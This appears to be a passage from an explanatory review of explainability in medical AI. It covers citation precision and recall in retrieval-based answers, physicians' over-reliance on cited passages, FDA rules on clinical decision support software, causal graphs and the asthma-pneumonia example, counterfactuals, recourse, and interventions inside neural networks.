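Support can be scored per citation or per statement. A citation counts as supporting if its source backs at least part of the system's statement about the patient, and a statement counts as fully supported if its sources together back all of it.

| Statements | Citations attached | Citations that support | Support for each statement |
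|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 7 | Full |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Partial |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| **10** | **12** | **9** | **Full for 6** |

The sources fully support 6 of the 10 statements (60%), and 9 of the 12 citations support their statement (75%). Researchers usually call the first figure citation recall and the second citation precision. Deleting the three irrelevant citations would raise precision to 100% without improving the support for any statement, so a developer who publishes only precision could make the system look much more reliable than it is.

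### What audits of medical citations have found

Language models that cite from memory often cite documents that don't exist. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* (2025), medical librarians checked 162 references that a chat tool based on GPT-4 had supplied without being asked, and could confirm the existence of only 60. Such results are probably too pessimistic for systems that search first, because a system that links to passages in its own library has much less opportunity to invent a document. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models without retrieval in neurocritical care, describes its own set-up as a conservative baseline that doesn't reflect optimised use.

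Retrieval does less to ensure that the cited sources support a model's statements. SourceCheckup is a method for testing this in medical answers. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, by the method's developers, reports that 30% of individual statements from GPT-4 with retrieval lacked support. GPT-4 is now old, and a current model may do better, but newer systems also search for longer, which seems to cause other problems. OpenTrain, a site that summarises AI research, describes a test of research agents, which read many web pages and write a report with citations. As two leading models went from 2 to 150 tool calls (searches and similar actions), the factual accuracy of their citations fell by about 42% on average.

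Physicians' own ratings of CORA's citations are similar to the SourceCheckup figures. They judged that 61% of the individual passages supported CORA's answer, and that 80% of the answers had at least one supporting passage. The second figure is higher because an answer counts if it has one supporting passage, even if the rest are irrelevant.

Some of these problems can be fixed. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improved both precision and recall for medical answers, and its automatic scores agreed well with experts' annotations. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) argues for validating and correcting each claim in a long answer individually. This makes sense because a paragraph with one link at the end may contain five claims, only two of which the source supports. It is harder to check at scale whether a source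 applies to the patient, because the same citation can be right for one patient and wrong for another.

### Whether the cited source shaped the answer

The list of sources under an answer is poor evidence of what the model used, because it may omit pages that shaped the answer and include pages that contributed nothing. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites Strauss and colleagues, who found that chat assistants with web search wrote many answers without opening any page, and at other times opened many pages and cited few.

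In CORA's benchmark results, GPT-5 answered 92.7% of the 2,207 questions correctly without documents and 93.0% with them. It must therefore have been right both times on at least 85.7% of the questions (92.7 + 93.0 − 100), so most of the time the citations accompanied an answer that GPT-5 could reach without them. The documents mattered more for case reports that came out after the models' training. On those, the open model Llama 4 improved from 51.3% to 62.2%, so retrieval must have changed the result for at least one question in ten. These comparisons are between having all the retrieved passages and having none, so they can't show which of the cited passages had an effect.

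A more direct test is to remove a cited passage, or change a dose in it, and see whether the answer changes. The result matters to a hospital that replaces an outdated guideline in the library and expects the advice to follow the new one, because a model that has been answering from memory may go on giving the old advice with a link to the new guideline. The result may not matter much to a doctor deciding about one patient, since a good trial is good evidence whether or not the model used it.

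### Quoting the patient's own record

One way to make citations influence a prediction is to choose the passages first and base the prediction on them. *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) did this for three predictions from health records: death within a year of leaving hospital, autism, and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The children's records in the autism and ADHD datasets averaged more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about the length of a novel.

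The system learns its search queries from past patients' outcomes, so it looks for passages that help predict the outcome, not just ones that mention it. A neural network makes the prediction from the retrieved passages and diagnostic codes. The attribution method Integrated Gradients then scores each passage's contribution to the prediction. A language model uses the top passages to write a rationale that gives each factor an exact quotation, a link to the source note, a line of reasoning and the attribution score. Another model then flags doubtful steps in the reasoning. In one example, the system gave a child an 84% chance of ADHD. It quoted notes that the child's father, brother and sister had the condition (+0.36) and that the child was born at 32 weeks (+0.28).

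Li and colleagues tested the ranking by giving the predictor only five passages per patient. With the five highest-ranked passages, its AUC for predicting death was 0.868, almost the same as the full system's 0.871. With five passages from an ordinary text search, it was 0.661. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so 0.5 is chance. These results are good evidence that the top passages contain most of what the predictor needs, at least across patients as a group. But the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for Integrated Gradients still apply to the individual attribution numbers. The written reasoning played no part in the prediction, because the language model added it afterwards.

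The rationales were much less reliable than their format suggests. Li and colleagues applied 22 checks to each one. Software checked that every quotation and link matched the record, and GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning followed from the quotations. They call a rationale faithful if it passes all 22 checks, which shows that it is supported but not that it describes the predictor. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the rationales for predictions of death, 65% passed, compared with 32% for ordinary retrieval. If the checks failed independently, a 65% pass rate would mean passing each check about 98% of the time (0.98²² ≈ 0.64). At least one quotation or link did not match the record in 27% of these rationales.

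Seven medical students gave the full rationale an average rating of 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for a standard language model explanation and 2.71 for a bare list of passages with their attributions. Six of the seven preferred the full rationale, although the standard explanation was easier to use. But the students could not see the records and, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, had to assume the quotations were genuine. The ratings therefore measure plausibility. The software's matching check can catch invented quotations for every patient with almost no effort, but it cannot detect when a rationale omits something, such as a later note in which a specialist ruled out the diagnosis.

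### Explanation as a means of checking

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only as far as they let them verify the output. When a doctor and a system disagree, the doctor benefits from the system by switching if it is right and standing firm if it is wrong. To do both, the doctor needs something that looks different in the two cases. An attribution chart can look equally sensible beside a right score and a wrong one. In Fok and Weld's maze example, a person can verify the answer by checking whether the drawn path reaches the exit without hitting a wall.

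The argument is about single decisions, whereas the developers who used LIME to find the word "Posting" learned something valuable about a program without verifying any particular output. It is persuasive about what a doctor needs at the bedside, and it supports using citations rather than charts. But it holds only if readers do the checking, have time to do it, and can settle the matter with what they check.

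Readers check a system's sources when it is easy to do so. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers who were not professional fact-checkers judged eight claims with the help of a language model. For each claim, they saw the model's verdict and certainty, and could open two documents on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information. In an earlier experiment with links to outside pages, people clicked a source only 22 to 28% of the time.

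The participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. These figures were almost the same whether or not participants also saw a written explanation. In the two groups that saw one, 55 to 57% of people opened every document, compared with 83% of those who saw no explanation. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions. The researchers hid where the documents came from, and some participants took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

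Participants had up to five minutes per claim. According to Hou and colleagues, clinicians can spare only two or three minutes to search the literature for each small decision. Appraising a trial also takes longer than reading a paragraph of news. Yang concedes that the literature prototype would mainly suit less urgent settings. Emergency physicians asked for one short summary of all the evidence, but a summary can leave out an important detail, and doctors would have to go back to the studies to check it. Some doctors take a shortcut by looking at who published the source. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (2026), American and Dutch physicians said they judged a model's references by the reliability of the source and its methods, which gave them a sense of security. But even an article in a reputable journal may not support the sentence that cites it.

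### When checking makes an error more convincing

Chanda and colleagues avoided the problem of unread sources by having physicians rate whether each cited passage supported the system's answer. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw CORA's answer, rated its cited passages, and could change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

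The most informative decisions are those in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians were justified in giving the passages some weight. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in which a passage seemed to support it (84%), and in 50 of the 75 in which none did (67%). But the physicians treated apparent support as something closer to proof, and gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases in which a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues conclude that a citation can replace the scrutiny it should encourage.

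That conclusion needs some caution because only 48 of these decisions involved wrong advice. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't separate the effect of the passages from that of the advice. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have rated the passages too highly. The study used only questions for which CORA had classified its passages as sufficient, and results could be worse on other questions.

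Chanda and colleagues' further claim that no source could truly have supported an incorrect answer seems too strong. A guideline may recommend a drug for a disease, and so support the sentence that cites it, even though the drug is wrong for a patient who is pregnant or has kidney failure. The physicians rated whether a passage contained enough information to support the answer. Also asking them whether it applied to the patient might have caught some of the errors, though the study did not test this. Chanda and colleagues suggest several similar designs, including a warning when retrieval was weak and a required check before a doctor changes an answer.

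### Evidence for and against each option

The maze example leaves out the problem of selective citation. One path is enough to show that a maze has a way through, and one genuine quotation is enough to show that a child's father has ADHD. But favourable trials, however many, can't show that a treatment is the best choice if the system has left out the unfavourable ones. A doctor could confirm that every citation exists, supports its sentence and applies to the patient, and still be misled.

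The evaluative AI proposal tries to deal with this. As Warren and colleagues describe it, the system gives evidence for and against each possible decision without recommending one. For the pneumonia patient, it would list reasons for and against intensive care, and do the same for an ordinary ward. The doctor would then have contrary evidence to weigh and no recommendation to defer to. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with bird photographs suggests both a benefit and a drawback, because rival examples helped people reject wrong answers but also made them reject more right ones.

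Warren and colleagues gave one group explanations that showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim and with each other, and how this affected the model's certainty. This group used 32% of the model's incorrect verdicts, compared with 39% for people who read an ordinary justification and 36% for those who saw no explanation, but the differences were not statistically significant. Some participants said the explanations of conflict helped them judge when to trust the system less, but one called them "very contradictory and confused". Pointing out a conflict is evidently not enough if the reader can't tell how to resolve it.

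A two-sided display also needs to show how strong the evidence is. If the column against a treatment contains one case report and the column for it contains ten randomised trials, giving them equal space makes the evidence look balanced when it isn't. Labelling each item by type of study would help, since doctors already know how to rank trials and case reports. However, four lists take longer to read than one, and the doctor still relies on the system to have searched properly for contrary evidence.

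### The American rule on independent review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from device oversight by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must offer one form of verifiability. The FDA's current interpretation of the criteria is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version from three weeks earlier. This guidance is not binding, but the criteria are part of the statute.

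Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the four criteria that software must meet to avoid FDA oversight as a device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's laboratory results or published studies. It must support a professional's decision, not replace it. And it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" rather than rely primarily on them. Software that fails any of these criteria can still be sold under FDA oversight.

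The word "basis" could mean the model's calculation or the grounds for believing its output. The FDA's recommendations mostly concern the grounds. The law firm Frier Levitt lists them as the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, from the law firm Katten, adds relevant information about the individual patient, including what remains unknown. A developer could supply all this for a black-box model without showing how it reached a particular score. Developers have nevertheless struggled with the criterion. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) says that the 2022 version seemed to require disclosures that were "virtually impossible to meet", and that companies could not tell how much they had to reveal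 while protecting proprietary information.

The criterion concerns what the software is for, not how professionals behave when they use it. CORA's display gave physicians an answer and the passages behind it, and required them to rate each passage. Even so, most of those who saw apparent support for a wrong answer gave up their own correct one. To find out whether a display enables independent review in practice, a regulator would need results like these, broken down by whether the advice was right.

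According to the National Law Review, the FDA now considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. In an example in Innolitics' transcript, under the criterion about supporting decisions, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. A pneumonia score that doctors use to decide on intensive care within the hour would probably count as a device too, even if it came with citations to many studies.

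## Causal explanations of the outcome and of the model

Doctors give weight to randomised trials because a trial shows what happens when somebody changes a treatment. A feature attribution or a set of similar patients' records can't show that. A causal explanation states what would change if someone altered something in the patient or in the model, and the same definition of a cause can apply to both.

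### What counts as an intervention

A low barometer reading predicts a storm, but moving the needle doesn't cause one. *Causation and Manipulability*, a philosophical encyclopedia entry, uses this example to discuss the idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way also changes E. "The right way" is hard to define. If an experimenter set the needle to match the air pressure, low readings would still go with storms. Similarly, a useless drug can seem to work if patients feel better just because they were given a drug.

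The philosopher James Woodward proposed four conditions that rule out such cases. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, quotes them in full. In simpler terms, an action is an intervention on X for testing whether X causes Y if:

1. the action changes X;
2. while it lasts, X stops depending on its usual causes;
3. the action affects Y only through X;
4. the action is statistically independent of the other causes of Y.

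X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. The drug that works only through the act of giving it violates the third condition, and the experimenter who checked the air pressure violates the fourth.

Judea Pearl (2009), in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, uses the do-operator to distinguish intervention from observation. P(death | high lactate) is the share of patients with high lactate who die. P(death | do(high lactate)) is the share who would die if someone forced lactate to be high in every patient. Pearl points out that ordinary probability theory cannot express the fact that symptoms do not cause diseases, only that the two occur together.

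A causal graph shows which of these changes would matter. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In a simple graph for the pneumonia patient, arrows run from the infection to low oxygen, from low oxygen to high lactate, and from low oxygen to death. To work out the effect of do(normal lactate), we delete every arrow that points into lactate, set lactate to normal and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. No arrow leads from lactate to death, so the risk of death stays the same.

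Doctors cannot set lactate directly. Pearl (2019) discusses the same difficulty for cholesterol and obesity in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, and argues that do(x) is still useful there as an ideal intervention that carries information about the effects of things people can change.

### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recall that neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate system, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where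 treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

The project's members assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care, which would make them look safe to send home. The members therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

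Some invented figures show how the pattern arises:

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without intensive care | 20% | 12% |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 8% | 5% |
| Share who receive intensive care | 95% | 10% |
| **Observed risk of death** | **8.6%** | **11.3%** |

The observed risk of death with asthma is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 20% = 8.6%, and without asthma it is 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 12% = 11.3%. Asthma makes death more likely whichever treatment a patient receives, yet a smaller share of patients with asthma die. A model trained on these patients would subtract about 3 points for asthma (8.6 − 11.3 = −2.7), much like the formula that gave our patient a score of 67.

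An attribution of −3 would then be faithful to the model. It would also be right about the world in one sense, because asthma lowers a patient's risk in this hospital by getting them into intensive care. It misleads only when someone uses it to decide on treatment. If the hospital reserved intensive care for patients with a predicted risk above 10%, it would turn away everyone with asthma, and deaths among them would rise from 86 to 200 in every 1,000. Ordinary validation would not reveal this problem, because among earlier patients held back from training, about 8.6% of those with asthma would have died, just as the model predicted.

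*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) describes the problem as a mismatch between two questions. The data could show how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but the hospitals wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The original researchers had stated that they were assuming the two answers would be similar for low-risk patients. That assumption was wrong for patients with asthma, and a readable model helped people notice the error.

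Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect a similar cause for these patterns. They suggest setting the asthma term to zero or using expert judgement to make it positive. Zero would still be wrong in the invented example, where asthma adds 8 points of risk without intensive care and 3 points with it. Choosing the right positive number requires estimating what would happen under each treatment, which can't be done by reading the model.

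The doctors, not the model, proposed intensive care as the explanation for the pattern. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that they thought it probable, and that they added that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. If so, earlier treatment accounts for part of the lower risk, and the graph needs another arrow to show this.

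### Why recording the treatment is not enough

An obvious remedy is to tell the model who received intensive care. This looks easy in the table only because the patients who did and didn't receive it are assumed to be otherwise alike. Real doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If a doctor changes the entry to say that she takes no medication, the predicted risk falls to 8%.

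The difference is probably due to a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, so it doesn't show that she would be safer without her medication. People with a history of high blood pressure are more likely to take the medication and more likely to develop heart disease, and the model has no record of that history. Training a model only on people who don't take the medication would have the same problem. Yet van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a heart-lung machine. All 58 used only patients who had received the treatment, although the main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

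They recommend "predictions under interventions", which estimate a patient's risk under each option the doctor is considering. For an asthma patient in the invented example, the screen would show 8% with intensive care and 20% without it. This would be a causal explanation of the outcome that the doctor could act on, and it would help with the decision more than any division of the score among lactate, oxygen and asthma. Estimating these risks from ordinary hospital records requires a causal graph, or equivalent assumptions, to decide which differences between patients to adjust for.

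### Where a causal graph comes from

The arrows in a causal graph can come from medical knowledge, experiments or a search through data. A search through data alone rarely determines them. Suppose that among 100 patients, 40 have both low oxygen and high lactate, 40 have neither, 10 have only low oxygen and 10 have only high lactate. A graph in which low oxygen causes high lactate fits these numbers, and so does one with the arrow reversed. The two graphs give different predictions about what would happen if someone made every patient's lactate normal. Under the first, 50 patients would still have low oxygen. Under the second, only 20 would, because 10 of the 50 patients with normal lactate have low oxygen. Records of another million patients with the same proportions would not show which graph is right.

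With more variables, the data can rule out some graphs, but only under a further assumption, which Pearl calls faithfulness or stability. The assumption is roughly that two effects do not cancel each other by coincidence. In the invented asthma example, they come close to cancelling. If 72.5% of patients with asthma received intensive care, instead of 95%, their observed risk would be 20% − 0.725 × 12% = 11.3%, the same as everyone else's. A search using data without treatment records would then find no connection between asthma and death.

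Pearl concludes that every causal claim depends on at least one causal assumption that observational data cannot test. Choosing the wrong variables can also create false patterns, even in huge datasets. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a British study of more than 17 million adults in which current smokers seemed less likely to die of COVID-19 than non-smokers. The model also included lung diseases, which smoking can cause, so it hid part of smoking's harm. The researchers had warned against interpreting the result causally, but policymakers in France almost excluded smokers from measures to protect vulnerable people.

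A randomised trial avoids much of this because chance decides who receives the treatment. But trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patients, and no hospital could ethically deny intensive care to people with asthma at random. The graph will therefore depend partly on expert judgement for many treatment decisions. A doctor can dispute a specific arrow in the graph, such as one from lactate to death, much more easily than a neural network's parameters.

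### Programs that fitted causes to the user

Early medical programs got their causal knowledge from people. MYCIN's rules often left out the reason behind a conclusion. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a prototype meant to supply those reasons by storing chains of causes. In its example, the chain runs from overactive parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium, to kidney stones.

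Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and every concept in the chain had a complexity rating. The program mentioned concepts whose complexity lay between the user's rating and two points above it. A user at level 3 learned that overactive glands raise the calcium in the blood, which causes stones. A user at level 6 got a longer chain, in which the glands stimulate cells that break down bone, the bone releases calcium into the blood, and the extra calcium passes into the urine and forms stones. Calcium in the blood was too simple a concept for level 6, but the program included it because it was rated as highly important. Users could ask for more detail at any time.

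The prototype also distinguished rules that run from cause to effect from rules that run from effect to cause. When a fetus's blood cells break down, they produce bilirubin, which can build up in the fluid around the fetus. A doctor who finds bilirubin there reasons backwards to the breakdown. When asked to justify this step, the program first explained how the breakdown produces bilirubin in the fluid. It then listed other possible sources, such as the mother's blood, to explain why the conclusion was uncertain. A SHAP chart doesn't distinguish causes from effects. It would be more informative if it marked low oxygen as a source of the patient's danger and lactate as a sign of it.

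Wallis and Shortliffe reported no test with users, so it isn't known whether doctors found these explanations better. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, describe other programs of the period that built a causal model of each patient's illness. If a patient's reported blood loss was too small to explain the degree of anaemia, such a program could look for another source of bleeding or flag a possible laboratory error. Software could turn the record of its reasoning into English. But causal reasoning was too slow to use in full on every case, so one strategy began with simple associations and used causal reasoning only if these failed. Few programs of any kind were advising doctors in practice at the time.

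### CARE-ECG

A recent system tries to combine a causal graph with neural networks. Khatibi, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-ECG*, describe how it reads an electrocardiogram:

1. A neural network condenses a ten-second tracing into a list of numbers, called latent factors, that are meant to represent features of the heartbeat.
2. Software sorts each factor into bands, such as low, middle and high.
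3. A graph connects the factors to diagnoses. Its first version comes from clinical knowledge, and a search algorithm then adjusts it to fit the data.
4. The graph gives each diagnosis a probability, based on the patient's bands.
5. To produce a counterfactual, the software looks for a single factor whose move to another band would change the most probable diagnosis.
6. A language model writes an explanation from the main factors and retrieved medical facts. If the text matches the facts poorly, the system writes it again from the facts alone.

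With GPT-4 as the language model, CARE-ECG answered 84% of questions on one test correctly, compared with 76% for the best of three rival systems. When Khatibi and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time, adding the graph raised the share of the graph's main factors that appeared in the written explanation from 0.73 to 0.83. This suggests that the explanations became more faithful to the graph, but it cannot show that the graph represents the heart correctly.

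Khatibi and colleagues warn that the arrows may reflect confounding or a side effect of the bands, and that a latent factor may not match any standard measurement. They also say that the counterfactuals describe how sensitive the model is, not what a treatment would do. This caution is justified because the formula calculates the probability of a diagnosis *given* the edited factors, without a do-operator. When a doctor asks whether shortening an interval between heartbeat signals would make a heart attack less likely, the answer therefore describes hearts that already have a shorter interval. Calling the graph causal encourages readers to mistake this for the effect of shortening the interval. Khatibi and colleagues leave clinician grading of the explanations to future work.

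### Reading a cause into an attribution

People draw causal conclusions from ordinary attributions too. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the results as evidence about the world, for example about which phone features customers want. To test how often such conclusions would be right, they simulated datasets with known relationships between inputs and outcome, trained models on them, and checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered the direction of each input's effect and the ranking of the inputs by importance.

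The explanations were often right on average, but some were far off, even when the model predicted well. Correlation between inputs reduced their accuracy the most. Wang and colleagues conclude that attributions can suggest hypotheses but shouldn't be used to confirm them. They also found that attributions were less trustworthy when equally accurate models produced different ones, so such disagreement can serve as a warning.

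That check would not have caught the asthma problem. The rule learner, the logistic regression and the model that Caruana and colleagues trained two decades later all associated asthma with lower risk. The pattern was in the data, and it misled people because of a difference in treatment. Agreement between models can show that an attribution doesn't depend on which model someone trained, but not what would happen if a doctor treated the patient differently.

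*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) gives some evidence of how this affects professionals. At six job centres in a European country, counsellors saw an algorithm's estimate of each person's risk of long-term unemployment. At three of the centres, they also saw the six inputs with the largest SHAP contributions. Counsellors became relatively more confident in their final assessment when these inputs included things they already seemed to regard as strong causes of unemployment. Wan and colleagues argue that an entry such as "aged over 56" describes an influence on the algorithm's estimate but is easily mistaken for a cause of unemployment. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because it measured counsellors' confidence and not what they thought the chart meant. The interpretation is also consistent with the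 response of the German cardiologists who liked the SHAP chart because it matched their own reasoning.

### The smallest change that alters the advice

A causal question about the model is much easier to answer, because anyone with access can change an input and run the model again. A counterfactual explanation is the result of a search for the smallest change that works. If *f* is the model, *x* is the patient's record and the hospital recommends intensive care at scores of 50 or more, the search looks for:

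x* = argmin d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 50

Here x′ is an altered record and *d* measures its distance from the real one. Our patient's formula starts at 10 points, adds 20 each for high lactate and low oxygen and 20 more for having both, and subtracts 3 for asthma. Changing either lactate or oxygen to normal lowers the score to 27, while removing asthma raises it to 70. If *d* counts changed entries, two answers are equally good: "with normal lactate, the score would have been below 50" and "with normal oxygen, the score would have been below 50".

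Software that displays a single counterfactual has to break the tie, and a doctor who sees only the lactate counterfactual may think that oxygen mattered less. Buijsman writes that such methods return a unique alternative for a given distance function, but that holds only if the function leaves no ties. He also notes that realistic distance functions are very hard to design. Whoever writes *d* must decide, for example, whether a ten-point drop in blood pressure is a bigger change than a slightly faster pulse, and that decision affects which explanation people see.

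A minimal sufficient reason answers the opposite question, which is what keeps the advice the same. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, define it (under the name "abductive explanation") as a smallest set of the patient's features that guarantees the model's decision, whatever values the other features take. A program can find one by trying to leave out each feature in turn:

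- Without asthma in the set, the score is 67 or 70. Both are above 50, so asthma can go.
- Without oxygen, the score could be as low as 27, so low oxygen has to stay.
- Without lactate, the score could also be as low as 27, so high lactate has to stay.

High lactate and low oxygen together are therefore sufficient for a high score, and neither is sufficient alone. This complements the counterfactuals, because changing either finding lowers the score below 50. The doctor can learn from this explanation that the high score requires both findings, which the two SHAP values of 30 don't show. But the explanation leaves out how far above 50 the score is, and checking every possible value of the remaining features can take a lot of computation for a large neural network.

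Sonna and Grastien use sufficient reasons to compare models with clinicians. Some symptoms are enough on their own for a clinician to make a diagnosis. If a model can reach the same diagnosis without using such a symptom, they count the case as misaligned, even though the diagnosis is right. Suppose doctors at the hospital treat low oxygen alone as enough for intensive care. Our patient's case counts as aligned, since the model's only sufficient reason includes low oxygen. But a patient whose only finding is low oxygen scores 30, so the model breaks the doctors' rule.

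The second result is worth knowing. In other cases the test seems too strict, because a patient may have two separate signs that each justify the diagnosis, and it isn't a flaw if the model could rely on either one. Still, the method lets doctors check a model against a rule they already use, which they can't do with a chart of contributions.

Lay people do not always prefer counterfactuals, either. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 54 people explained what vehicles did in 14 driving scenarios, and 382 others rated the explanations. The raters scored explanations that gave a purpose higher than counterfactual ones. Earlier studies that found a preference for counterfactuals had used very simple algorithms, such as a check on whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. A pneumonia score, which has no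 goal of its own, is probably closer to the alcohol check than to a car in traffic.

### Changing the reading or the illness

Editing an entry is a clean intervention on the model but does not affect the patient. Even a real treatment can improve a reading more than it improves the illness. For example, extra oxygen through a mask may bring the patient's oxygen reading back to normal while the infection continues. The score would drop from 67 to 27 although the patient still needed the mask. If the model was trained on people who were breathing without help, 27 is the score of a much healthier person.

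Recourse is advice about what someone could *do* to get a different decision. Researchers often discuss it together with counterfactuals, and the two are easy to confuse, but good recourse has to search through possible actions instead of possible edits:

a* = argmin cost(a), subject to f(x after do(a)) < 50

An action can change several inputs at once, so the software needs a causal graph to predict the new record. In the simple graph above, restoring the oxygen supply also lets lactate return to normal. The record would then show two normal findings and a score of 10 − 3 = 7, whereas a counterfactual that changed only the oxygen entry would give 27. The graph also rules out useless advice, such as removing a patient's history of asthma, which no treatment can do and which would raise the score.

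Even correct recourse is only guaranteed to change the decision. A treatment that cleared lactate from the blood without restoring the oxygen supply would count as successful recourse, because it lowers the score to 27. A rejected loan applicant might be content with any action that changes the bank's answer, but a doctor needs one that changes the patient's outcome. The software would therefore have to check the action against a causal model of the illness as well as against *f*. Van Geloven and colleagues set the same requirement for predictions that guide treatment, and it depends on the same untestable assumptions.

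### Interventions inside a network

Developers can also intervene between the input and the output. They run the model on one patient and record the value of an internal unit. Then they run it on a second patient, replace that unit's value with the recorded one, and see how the output changes. If a unit carries the lactate finding, inserting its value from a patient with normal lactate should lower our patient's score from 67 to 27, just as editing the entry would. Buijsman also mentions methods that describe a whole network with a simpler set of equations, which should produce the same results.

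Such a test can refute a proposed account of the network, which is a real advantage over asking whether the account sounds right. But two accounts can pass every test equally well. Suppose a network calculates the pneumonia score with two internal units. Count an abnormal finding as 1 and a normal one as 0. Unit *a* adds the lactate and oxygen findings, and unit *b* subtracts oxygen from lactate. The next layer then calculates:

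score = 10 + 20a + 5(a² − b²) − 3 for asthma

Our patient has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, which gives 10 + 40 + 20 − 3 = 67. One developer says that the network counts the abnormal findings and separately keeps track of which one is present. Another says that it stores lactate and oxygen separately, with lactate as (*a* + *b*)/2 and oxygen as (*a* − *b*)/2. To test the second account, the developers change lactate from 1 to 0 and leave oxygen at 1 by setting *a* to 1 and *b* to −1. The score becomes 10 + 20 + 0 − 3 = 27. Both accounts predict this result, since under the first account the units now indicate one abnormal finding, low oxygen. Each account translates exactly into the other, so no intervention on these two units can distinguish them.

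These could fairly be described as the same account in two vocabularies. That is harder to defend for a large network, where developers may search through many possible translations for one that fits. If there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be, it may do much of the calculation that they attribute to the network.

A more practical problem is that the interventions can support more than one label for the same unit. A unit that becomes active when both findings are abnormal could be called "severe oxygen shortage" or "two abnormal test results", and the interventions would support either name. If a patient's lactate were high for some other reason, such as a side effect of a drug, the unit would respond as before, but a doctor who read the first label would be misinformed.

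### Whether a model has causes at all

Buijsman thinks that it is, strictly speaking, a mistake to talk of causes inside a model. A trained model is a mathematical function, and software in general is an abstract object that can run on any suitable machine. Electrical events in a particular computer do cause "67" to appear on a screen, and so Erasmus and colleagues described a network's processing of a medical image as causal. But someone who asks why the model returned 67 expects an answer that would be equally true on another hospital's computer. In Buijsman's view, this makes the answer closer to a mathematical explanation than to a physiological one.

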